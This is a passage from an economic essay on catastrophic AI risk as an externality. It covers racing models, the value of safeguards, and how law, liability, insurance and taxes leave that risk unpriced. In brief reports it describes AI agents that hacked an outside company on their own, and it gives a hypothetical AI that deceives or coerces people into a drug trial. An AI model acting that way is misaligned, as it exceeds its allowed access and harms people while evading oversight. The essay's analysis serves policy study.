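
The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as regulators. But the people who build AI are exposed to a catastrophe along with everyone else, unlike the owner of a dye works, who can live upstream of its pollution, so perhaps they have already internalized the risk.

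They have internalized a very small part of it. In the invented example, 10 million deaths among eight billion people means that each person has a 1 in 800 chance of dying if the disaster happens. Each person's chance of dying because of the release is 1 in 800,000. At $10 million a life, that second risk is valued at $12.50 per person. If the company has 5,000 employees, the risk to their lives comes to $62,500, compared with $100 billion for everyone else.

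A founder's own expected loss is larger when the risk is extinction, but still smaller than her gain from the release. If she faces a 0.1% chance of extinction, she should pay $10,000 to avoid it if she values her life at $10 million, and $1 million if she values it at $1 billion. If she owns a tenth of the company and the release is worth $10 billion, her share is $1 billion.

Traffic congestion, which is on Heath's own list, is a good parallel. Every driver in a traffic jam suffers from it, but congestion is still an externality because each driver bears only a tiny part of the delay he causes. For the same reason, catastrophic AI risk would still be largely an externality if everyone on Earth were a paying customer of the AI company, since each customer's purchase would put the other eight billion people at risk.

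Many people nevertheless expect that a large enough danger would frighten developers into stopping. The economist David Tan disputes this. His model, which first appeared in December 2025, is the subject of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Deployment costs the first player an investment *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the loser of the race gets a share *S*. Otherwise it ruins both players, at a cost of *D* to each. Their expected payoffs are:

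- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player wants to go first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the follower gets none of the prize, a player will race whenever the prize is worth more than *I*/*π*. But the leader's payoff is positive only when the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region", where players race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

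Suppose the investment is $10 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and ruin would cost each player $1 trillion. The players will race for any prize above about $11 billion, but deployment makes sense for the leader only if the prize is above $122 billion. If ruin would cost $2 trillion instead, the deployment threshold rises to $233 billion while the racing threshold stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region between the two thresholds.

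Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason each country has to hold back. In the AI race, a player who holds back suffers the same ruin as the one who deploys.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 85%, going first reduces the expected cost of ruin by $50 billion (5% of $1 trillion). The more it fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to go first. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited accident, a "warning shot", would slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. By the same arithmetic, a developer that trusted its rival's safety work would be more willing to wait, but developers do not often express such trust.

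The follower's payoff in Tan's model includes the full risk of ruin, which amounts to a strong assumption that if one player waits, the rival will deploy anyway, and no more safely. If neither player deployed, neither would gain or lose anything, and both would be better off than in the suicide region. A player who trusted the other to wait would therefore wait too. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in a 2025 model for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they modelled the decision to start a race, whereas he models a race already under way. Whether fear can stop developers thus depends on whether they believe that their own restraint would affect anyone else's, which cannot be determined from the algebra.

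Another assumption, that the loser gets nothing, looks too strong for today's market, where several companies sell leading models. But the result holds under a milder one. If the loser in the example got 30% of the prize, the players would race above $28 billion instead of $11 billion, which is still far below the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the leader. The loser would have to get about 48% for the players to wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together.

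Whichever model is right, the externality remains even when the danger is shared. Tan's planner counts the loss from ruin to both players, while even the most prudent leader counts only their own. The model has only two players, and adding a few billion bystanders would greatly increase the planner's total without changing the leader's.

### When nobody is left to bargain

If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue the developer or receive the money, as Tan points out about penalties that apply only after an existential disaster. It would be odd to conclude that the disaster therefore had no cost, since a murderer is still to blame when his victim leaves no heirs. With no survivors, no lawsuit could put a price on the loss, which makes the externality harder to correct. But living people can still value the risk in advance, which is all the formula requires.

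A more serious doubt comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would negotiate an efficient result regardless of who had the law on their side. The fishery's payment to the dye works would be such a bargain. So if outsiders really lose more from a release than the company gains, why don't they pay the company not to go ahead?

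In the invented example, if eight billion people each paid the company $1.50 to hold back its model, it would receive $12 billion, more than the $10 billion it expected to earn. Each person would be rid of a risk that costs them $12.50, so almost everybody would be about $11 better off. But each person would do better still by letting the others pay, as with the street lamp. Even if someone collected the money, a second company could announce a similar model and ask for another $12 billion. Bargains among billions of people are hopeless, so Coase's argument explains why a cost like this stays unpriced, but it gives no reason to think that the cost is small.

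Future people cannot take part in any bargain. Extinction would also prevent them from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that would harm them. Pareto efficiency does not clearly settle the question, because it compares how well off the same people are in two situations. Counting future people would multiply the expected cost, perhaps by thousands or millions, but the argument does not depend on them, because all 10 million victims in the example are alive today.

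### When people disagree about the odds

Nobody knows how much a particular release adds to the probability of disaster, and the published estimates mostly concern other questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Spread evenly over 100 major releases, that is roughly 0.2% each, so the 0.1% in the example is not wildly pessimistic by these experts' standards. However, the experts' definition of a catastrophe included anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. At $10 million a life, the disaster in the example would cost $100 trillion, a thousand times that monetary threshold. The paper also warns that its figures summarise what experts believe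 and are not measured frequencies.

This uncertainty causes a problem for a theory built on Pareto efficiency. Suppose two men agree to fight a duel because each is 90% sure that he will win. Beforehand, both expect to gain, so the duel looks like a Pareto improvement by their own beliefs, but afterward one of them is dead. They agreed only because at least one of them was badly wrong about his chances. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

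Agreement about AI may be spurious in the same way. Two developers may both welcome a race because each is confident that its own system is the safe one. An investor may buy shares because she thinks the risk is zero, while the employee who sells them to her thinks it is 10% and wants to spend the money before a disaster happens. Both are happy with the trade, but that is no evidence that the share price includes the cost of a disaster.

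Judging a release by its outcome doesn't help a manager much, because she has to decide before she knows whether it will lead to disaster or may be a great success. She therefore needs a probability of disaster, and there is no neutral way to choose one when honest experts differ a hundredfold. This weakens any estimate of how large the externality is, but it is less of a problem for the claim that there is one. Outsiders have not agreed to the risk, because no developer has asked them. The release imposes a cost on them if it adds any risk at all, and many of the developers' own leaders accept that the technology in general does.

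### Losses without a finite price

The worked example has one kind of disaster, but a real release might lead to many, from a week of disruption at a hospital to extinction. The expected cost then depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the disasters get worse. Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of killing a million people, and each disaster ten times larger is ten times less likely. Every step up adds another 10,000 expected deaths, until the death toll reaches the population of the world. If each tenfold step makes a disaster only five times less likely, extinction alone accounts for nearly half of all expected deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. The estimate of the total cost then depends mostly on the event people know least about.

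The economist Martin Weitzman made an extreme version of this argument in a 2009 paper on climate change. People have little experience of very bad outcomes, so they cannot be sure how fast the probabilities fall as outcomes get worse, and this uncertainty makes the tail of the distribution fatter. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption about welfare, that the harm from losing a little more grows without limit as people approach having nothing. On those assumptions, the expected loss is infinite, and no tax or insurance premium would be high enough.

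Putting an infinite cost in the formula has absurd implications. It would rule out any activity with even the slightest chance of ending humanity, and perhaps also rule out banning that activity, if it might prevent extinction from another cause. Setting an upper limit on the value of human survival removes the infinity. The example does this by pricing eight billion lives at $10 million each, which gives a finite total of $80 quadrillion, though this figure should not be taken very seriously.

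Tan cites Weitzman's work as a reason for strong precaution when the odds of a catastrophe are deeply uncertain. That seems more sensible than using it to calculate a price. A developer can often tell which of two safety measures would do more to reduce the chance of the worst outcomes, and what each would cost, without knowing what price to put on those outcomes.

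## Whether AI's public benefits offset the risk

AI can benefit outsiders as well as harm them. If a new model helps a laboratory find a drug, patients may benefit by far more than the laboratory paid for the model. A developer could fairly object to a theory under which every harm to outsiders counts against it but the benefits to them don't count in its favor.

In the worked example, the company earns $10 billion from the release and bears an expected loss of $1 billion, for a net gain of $9 billion. Outsiders bear an expected cost of $100 billion, so the release does more good than harm only if the public, meaning everyone outside the company, gains more than $91 billion from it. The public includes customers, who gain whenever a model is worth more to them than they pay for it.

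### How much of an innovation's value its maker keeps

Benefits on that scale are quite possible. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gives spillovers from technological progress as a standard example of a positive externality, because inventions help people who never paid for them. Markets tend to produce too little of anything with this effect. Korinek also points out that the first welfare theorem is about distributing existing resources and does not apply to technological progress, so competition may lead firms to produce the wrong inventions as well as too few.

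In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus used data on American business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of innovation. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. Innovators kept around 7% at first, and competition then eroded their extra profits by about a fifth each year.

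If the company's $10 billion is 2.2% of what its model is worth to society, everyone else gains about $445 billion, and the release passes easily. It would pass even if the company kept 9% of the value. This is a strong argument against the view that AI companies obviously do more harm than good.

However, Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of innovations and may not fit any particular one. Some of the company's $10 billion may come from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival, in which case the public gains much less than the earnings suggest. The figure also does not show how much of the benefit is an externality. A customer who pays $20 a month for a service worth $100 to her is $80 better off, but her gain is not an externality because she is a party to the sale. It counts towards the $91 billion but does not help a neighbour who bears the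 risk and never uses AI.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

Medicine offers some of the best evidence that AI could bring large benefits. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the design. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate AI program with the full case file reveals only what they ask for. MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for flaws in the leading diagnosis and another who objects to expensive tests.

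EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians found it in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without it. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study, in which an OpenAI model diagnosed 67% of emergency patients correctly or nearly correctly, compared with 55% for physicians.

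Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and the patients were simulated, so their health could not improve or worsen. The study therefore shows that the system is impressively good at diagnosis, but not how many lives it would save. Microsoft plans to test the system on real patients at a Boston hospital but has not given a start date.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

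Suppose the public gains $230 billion from the release in the worked example. Adding the company's $10 billion and subtracting $101 billion for the risk leaves a net gain of $139 billion. Whether this makes the release acceptable depends on what efficiency requires.

The strictest test is an actual Pareto improvement, in which at least one person ends up better off and nobody ends up worse off. Under this test, no gain to some people, however large, can offset an uncompensated loss to others. The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is much more permissive. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never actually compensate anyone. A test of expected gains falls between the two. A change passes this test if each person, before knowing how things will turn out, can expect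 to benefit.

The release passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because its total benefits exceed its total costs. Whether it passes the expected-gain test depends on who gets the benefits. If all eight billion people share the $230 billion equally, each gains about $29 and bears a risk worth $12.50, so everyone can expect to benefit. But if a billion people in rich countries get all of it, they gain $230 each, while the other seven billion get nothing and still bear the risk. The winners could pay them $87.5 billion in compensation and keep most of their gain, but no one has arranged for them to do so. The $87.5 billion is probably too high, because $10 million is an American price for a life and poor people can afford to pay much less for safety, but they would still be owed some compensation that they don't receive.

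Heath's theory cannot require every competitive act to be an actual Pareto improvement, because it allows a baker to cut her prices at a rival's expense. He needs to justify the general rule that permits price cuts. He does this in *Ethics for Capitalists* by asking what rules people could reasonably agree to, and a test of expected gains seems to fit that question best. Bakers can accept price competition because they also buy shoes, flour and insurance in competitive markets, and most of them gain more from competition as customers than they lose from it as bakers.

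The Kaldor-Hicks test fits much less well, since people have little reason to agree to a loss merely because somebody could have compensated them for it. Its defenders reply that if a society makes many decisions this way, people who lose from one will gain from others, so nearly everyone benefits over time. That argument is reasonable for deciding where to build roads but poor for a catastrophe, because the people it kills cannot benefit from later decisions.

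Developers can still point out that people accept small risks from each other all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also drive, ride buses or receive deliveries. Nearly everyone therefore benefits from a rule that permits driving, and would benefit even more if the rule also required working brakes.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Everyone in the model is alike, so whatever is best in total is also best for each person, and the Kaldor-Hicks and expected-gain tests give the same result.

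Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. At a 1% annual risk, the expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 6% of a year's consumption, which is worth accepting for a gain of 10%. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the beginning, so they should never start.

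How long it takes to reach the stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for a person's well-being at consumption *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* if *γ* = 1

Death counts as zero, and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. The higher *γ* is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. Jones (2025) illustrates this loss of value in a presentation with the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which people do not need. If consumption, *c*, is measured so that today's American average is 1, well-being is 6 + log *c* when *γ* is 1 and 7 − 1/*c* when *γ* is 2. Both formulas give 6 today. If consumption rises 55-fold, well-being rises to 10 when *γ* is 1 but only to 6.98 when *γ* is 2. With *γ* at 2, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above 7.

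When *γ* is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. When *γ* is 3, they should accept only about a 2% risk.

In a second version of the model, people take the whole risk at once. If they decline, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100. The table shows the highest chance of extinction they should accept:

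| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth would raise well-being from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise never grow, people should accept at most a one in seven chance, about 14%, of losing everything to get it. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1%.

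Halving the death rate makes such a difference because it doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Longer lives do not lose their value as extra consumption does, and people are trading one risk of death against another. A developer who wants to use Jones's results should therefore talk about curing cancer and heart disease rather than about wealth. But the halved death rate is an assumption of the model, and no existing AI system comes close to achieving it.

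The results also depend on the assumption that a 10% chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

Jones notes that the poor would accept larger gambles than the rich. By his formula, with *γ* at 2 and a 1% annual risk, somebody who consumes half the American average should want the AI to run for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. Somebody who consumes twice the average should want it never to be switched on, even if they agree about the danger. The poorer person's reason for accepting the risk disappears if the gains go to somebody else.

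### What a safeguard costs and what it saves

These figures compare AI with no AI, but a developer can usually choose between several ways of building and releasing a model. The dye works has a similar choice, because it could make the same dyes and treat the waste. The dyes may be worth millions to the people who wear the clothes, but that value does not justify dumping. The only benefit of dumping is the $100,000 it saves the works, and it costs the fishery $300,000.

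Pareto efficiency raises the same marginal question of what one more precaution would cost and save. A release is inefficient if some other way of doing it would leave everybody better off. Suppose the public benefits in the worked example were exactly $100 billion, cancelling the cost to outsiders. A release without the $2 billion testing programme would still be inefficient, because the programme would halve the risk and save outsiders $50 billion. Each outsider could pay 25 cents for it and be about $6 better off.

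Benefits can reasonably offset harms when the two can't be separated, as with a vaccine that has a rare and unavoidable side effect. A developer that can reduce the harm while keeping most of the benefit should count the two separately. Heath's 2023 list of duties supports this, because a firm that skips a cheap and effective safeguard has not minimised its externalities, however much good its product does.

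In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. U.S. government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its annual output to fight Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

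In Jones's main case, people face a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Safety work could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation does not count any benefit to future generations. When he varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending is 8.1% of output on average, and it is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations.

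In a third of the cases, the optimal amount of safety spending was zero. Spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and safety work does little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same, even the first dollar costs more than it saves. The worked example has the same 0.1% risk, but the testing is well worth its cost because $2 billion is enough to halve that risk. A developer therefore needs to know how well its safeguards work as much as how dangerous its model is, and good evidence on either is scarce. Jones has little doubt that the companies will spend too little if left alone. He sees "huge externalities" in what they do and calls the result without intervention "almost certainly Pareto inefficient".

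Safeguards can also delay a model's release. Suppose again that the public gains $230 billion from the model and the company earns $10 billion, spread evenly over the two years before a better model replaces it. Each month of delay then loses $10 billion. If the testing takes a month, the testing and delay together cost $12 billion and save about $50 billion, so the company should wait. It should accept a delay of up to nearly five months. But if the added risk is only 0.01%, the testing saves about $5 billion, and a delay of more than nine days is too long.

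This calculation assumes that the next model arrives on time. If every later model is also a month late, the loss is greater and may include lives. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually halve that number, reaching that point a year later means about 30 million more deaths. To save as many people now alive, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by nearly 0.4 percentage points. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for speed, because many of the 30 million would be old, whereas extinction would also kill children.

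Delaying a frontier model by a month is unlikely to delay a cure by a month, because drug trials and hospitals have their own timetables. Nori and colleagues reached about 80% on the difficult cases with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Better use of older models could therefore bring some of the medical benefits while developers spend longer testing new ones. This argument is weaker for benefits that need the newest models, such as solving research problems that older ones cannot.

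Developers should also account for rivals in the same way when they estimate benefits as when they estimate risks. If a company says its model adds little risk because customers could get a similar one elsewhere, then the model also adds little benefit, and the public loses almost nothing if the company waits a month for more tests. If it claims credit for benefits that no rival could provide, it should also accept responsibility for the dangers that come with the same capabilities. Some companies add that the public is safer when a careful firm leads, but that depends on how its rivals respond.

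## Why law, liability and insurance leave the risk largely unpriced

If developers had to pay for the risk they impose, Heath's theory would have little to add. In the worked example, a charge of $100 billion would stop a release that earns $10 billion, whatever the managers' ethics, but no developer faces such a charge. The laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to explain how they manage the risk, and the usual ways of making firms pay for harm work badly when the harm could exceed the value of everything the firm owns.

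### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

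The law defines catastrophe broadly, as any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

However, SB 53 does not set a limit on risk. The California Legislature's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain what they do. A developer could apparently comply by publishing and following a framework that tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If the company in the worked example earns its $10 billion evenly over two years, it makes $1 million in less than two hours.

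New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that Illinois has a similar framework.

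The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine |
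|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the European fine could reach $3 billion, more than the $2 billion cost of the testing programme in the worked example. So the EU rules could change a developer's behaviour if the Commission enforces them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about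 whether the Act applies to those incidents.

The United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he has expressed openness to more guardrails. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California has since expanded its AI regulation. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws from September 2026 that set standards for independent AI auditors, though unregistered auditors may keep working until 2029. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered new safety rules that month, reviving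 parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024.

None of these laws makes a developer pay in proportion to the danger. The EU rules come closest to capping the risk, because a developer has to reduce it and the Commission can withdraw the model. But under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, each developer writes its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable.

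### What the Paris Call adds

Several developers have also made promises that go beyond these laws. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The text, given in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. Developers also promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room to decide when testing is appropriate.

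In the passage most relevant to the price of risk, governments recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including cross-border damage. They do not say who should pay or how much.

The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and it sets no common risk limits. A developer that keeps its promises will be easier to monitor and to stop, but it will still pay nothing for the risk.

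### Suing the developer

Lawsuits are the traditional way to make a firm pay for the harm it does. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but have not settled whether frontier AI counts as one. In the EU, a new directive makes producers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective software sold after 9 December 2026.

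A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it might owe. Legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a firm tends to take too little care, because it ignores the harm it could never pay for. In the worked example, the disaster would cost outsiders $100 trillion, and the company is worth $1 trillion. Even if every victim sued and won, together they could recover only 1% of their losses, so the company's expected bill is only $1 billion.

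Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability when a firm cannot pay in full. Suppose a court would consider the company careful if it ran the testing programme that halves the risk. Under strict liability, the tests save the company $500 million in expected damages, since it would still have to pay if a disaster happened anyway. Under negligence, they save it the whole $1 billion, because a careful company owes nothing. Neither saving covers the $2 billion cost, but if the tests cost $800 million, the company would run them under negligence and not under strict liability. But a court applying negligence has to know what a careful developer would have done, and there is little agreement about that.

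Victims would also have to prove causation. Suppose a terrorist group releases a virus after consulting two textbooks and two companies' chatbots. To win a claim against one company, the victims' families would have to show that its chatbot made a difference, and the company would reply that the terrorists' crime was the real cause. If the group ran an open-weight model on its own computers, there may be no record of what the group asked. Smaller costs can be just as hard to recover. American courts often reject negligence claims from people who have lost only money and had no prior relationship with the defendant, so the website owners who had to patch PHP in October 2026 would probably struggle to recover their costs from anybody.

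No court could award damages after a disaster that killed everyone. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that courts charge for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In one of his illustrations, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages for the far worse things that a system willing to do this might have done.

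Suppose the release in the worked example has a 20% chance of causing a near miss that does $10 million of damage. The company could not pay for $99 trillion of the damage from the full disaster, and a 0.1% chance of that loss is an expected loss of $99 billion. To charge the company for it through near misses, a court would have to award $495 billion for each one ($99 billion divided by 20%). A company worth $1 trillion could pay that. But if the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the award would have to be almost $2 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. In this example, Weil's method can recover the full cost only if near misses are at least about a hundred times as likely as the disaster.

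AI agents have already caused incidents that might count. Swenson reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five developers, alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI did not notice for days.

An award of the size Weil's method requires would be hard to win. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and a punitive award of $495 billion would be 49,500 times ordinary damages of $10 million. Most states also require proof of malice or recklessness. Awards this large would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, and SB 53 would not always stop them, because most of its categories of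 reportable incident require that somebody has already been hurt. The method would not cover a danger that gives no warning, such as a model that helps one group make one very effective virus.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

An insurance premium puts a price on risk, which a firm pays before anything goes wrong. A factory that installs sprinklers may pay less for fire insurance, so it has a reason to install them even if it never has a fire. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) describe how rising premiums led owners of American commercial buildings to fit new roofs. They hope insurers will reward careful AI companies in the same way.

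A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy full liability insurance, because it would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Insurance would therefore have to be compulsory to price the risk of a catastrophe, and neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models require it.

Insurers may not want to sell such cover either. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.0003% of the loss in the worked example. According to the complaint against the five developers, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might not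 be able to insure a catastrophic AI incident.

Insurers make money by pooling many losses that are unlikely to happen at once. If one house burns down, the premiums on thousands of others pay for it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that AI losses could happen together, because many industries rely on the same few models and one fault could spread through all of them. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. They suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could help with a loss of a few billion dollars, but could not cover $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

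Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not fully cover reactors and companies would not build them without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large US reactors share the excess, up to about $160 million for each reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion, and leaves Congress to decide who pays the rest.

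Copying this system for AI would guarantee compensation after a moderate accident. It would also give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. But the cap would worsen the incentive problem for the largest disasters. If the company in the worked example owed at most $16 billion, its expected bill would fall from $1 billion to $16 million.

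Removing the cap would not solve the problem. Japan makes nuclear operators liable without limit, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company had only ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima plant when it melted down in 2011. Compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion, and the company survived only because the government lent it the money. Countries with nuclear power therefore require a regulator to license each reactor before it can run, rather than relying on liability to keep it safe. The United States has no such requirement for frontier models.

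### Taxing a probability

A tax avoids several of these difficulties. Nobody has to prove who caused a disaster, and the government collects the money beforehand, so collection doesn't depend on the government surviving. Economists call a tax equal to the harm done to outsiders a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea in 1920. For the release in the worked example, the tax would be $100 billion.

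Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share its gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. They add that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. Neither tax depends on how dangerous a company's models are.

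A tax on catastrophic risk is hard to set because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe the way an inspector measures sulphur in smoke. The right tax is $100 billion if the added risk is 0.1% but $1 billion if it is 0.001%, and experts disagree by at least a factor of 100. A government would probably have to tax something it can measure, such as computing power. Suppose two developers use the same amount of computing power, but one spends $2 billion on testing and halves its risk. Both pay the same tax, so the tax doesn't reward the testing. The careful developer may even pay more, since tests use computing power too. A company could also avoid the tax by moving its computing to a country without one.

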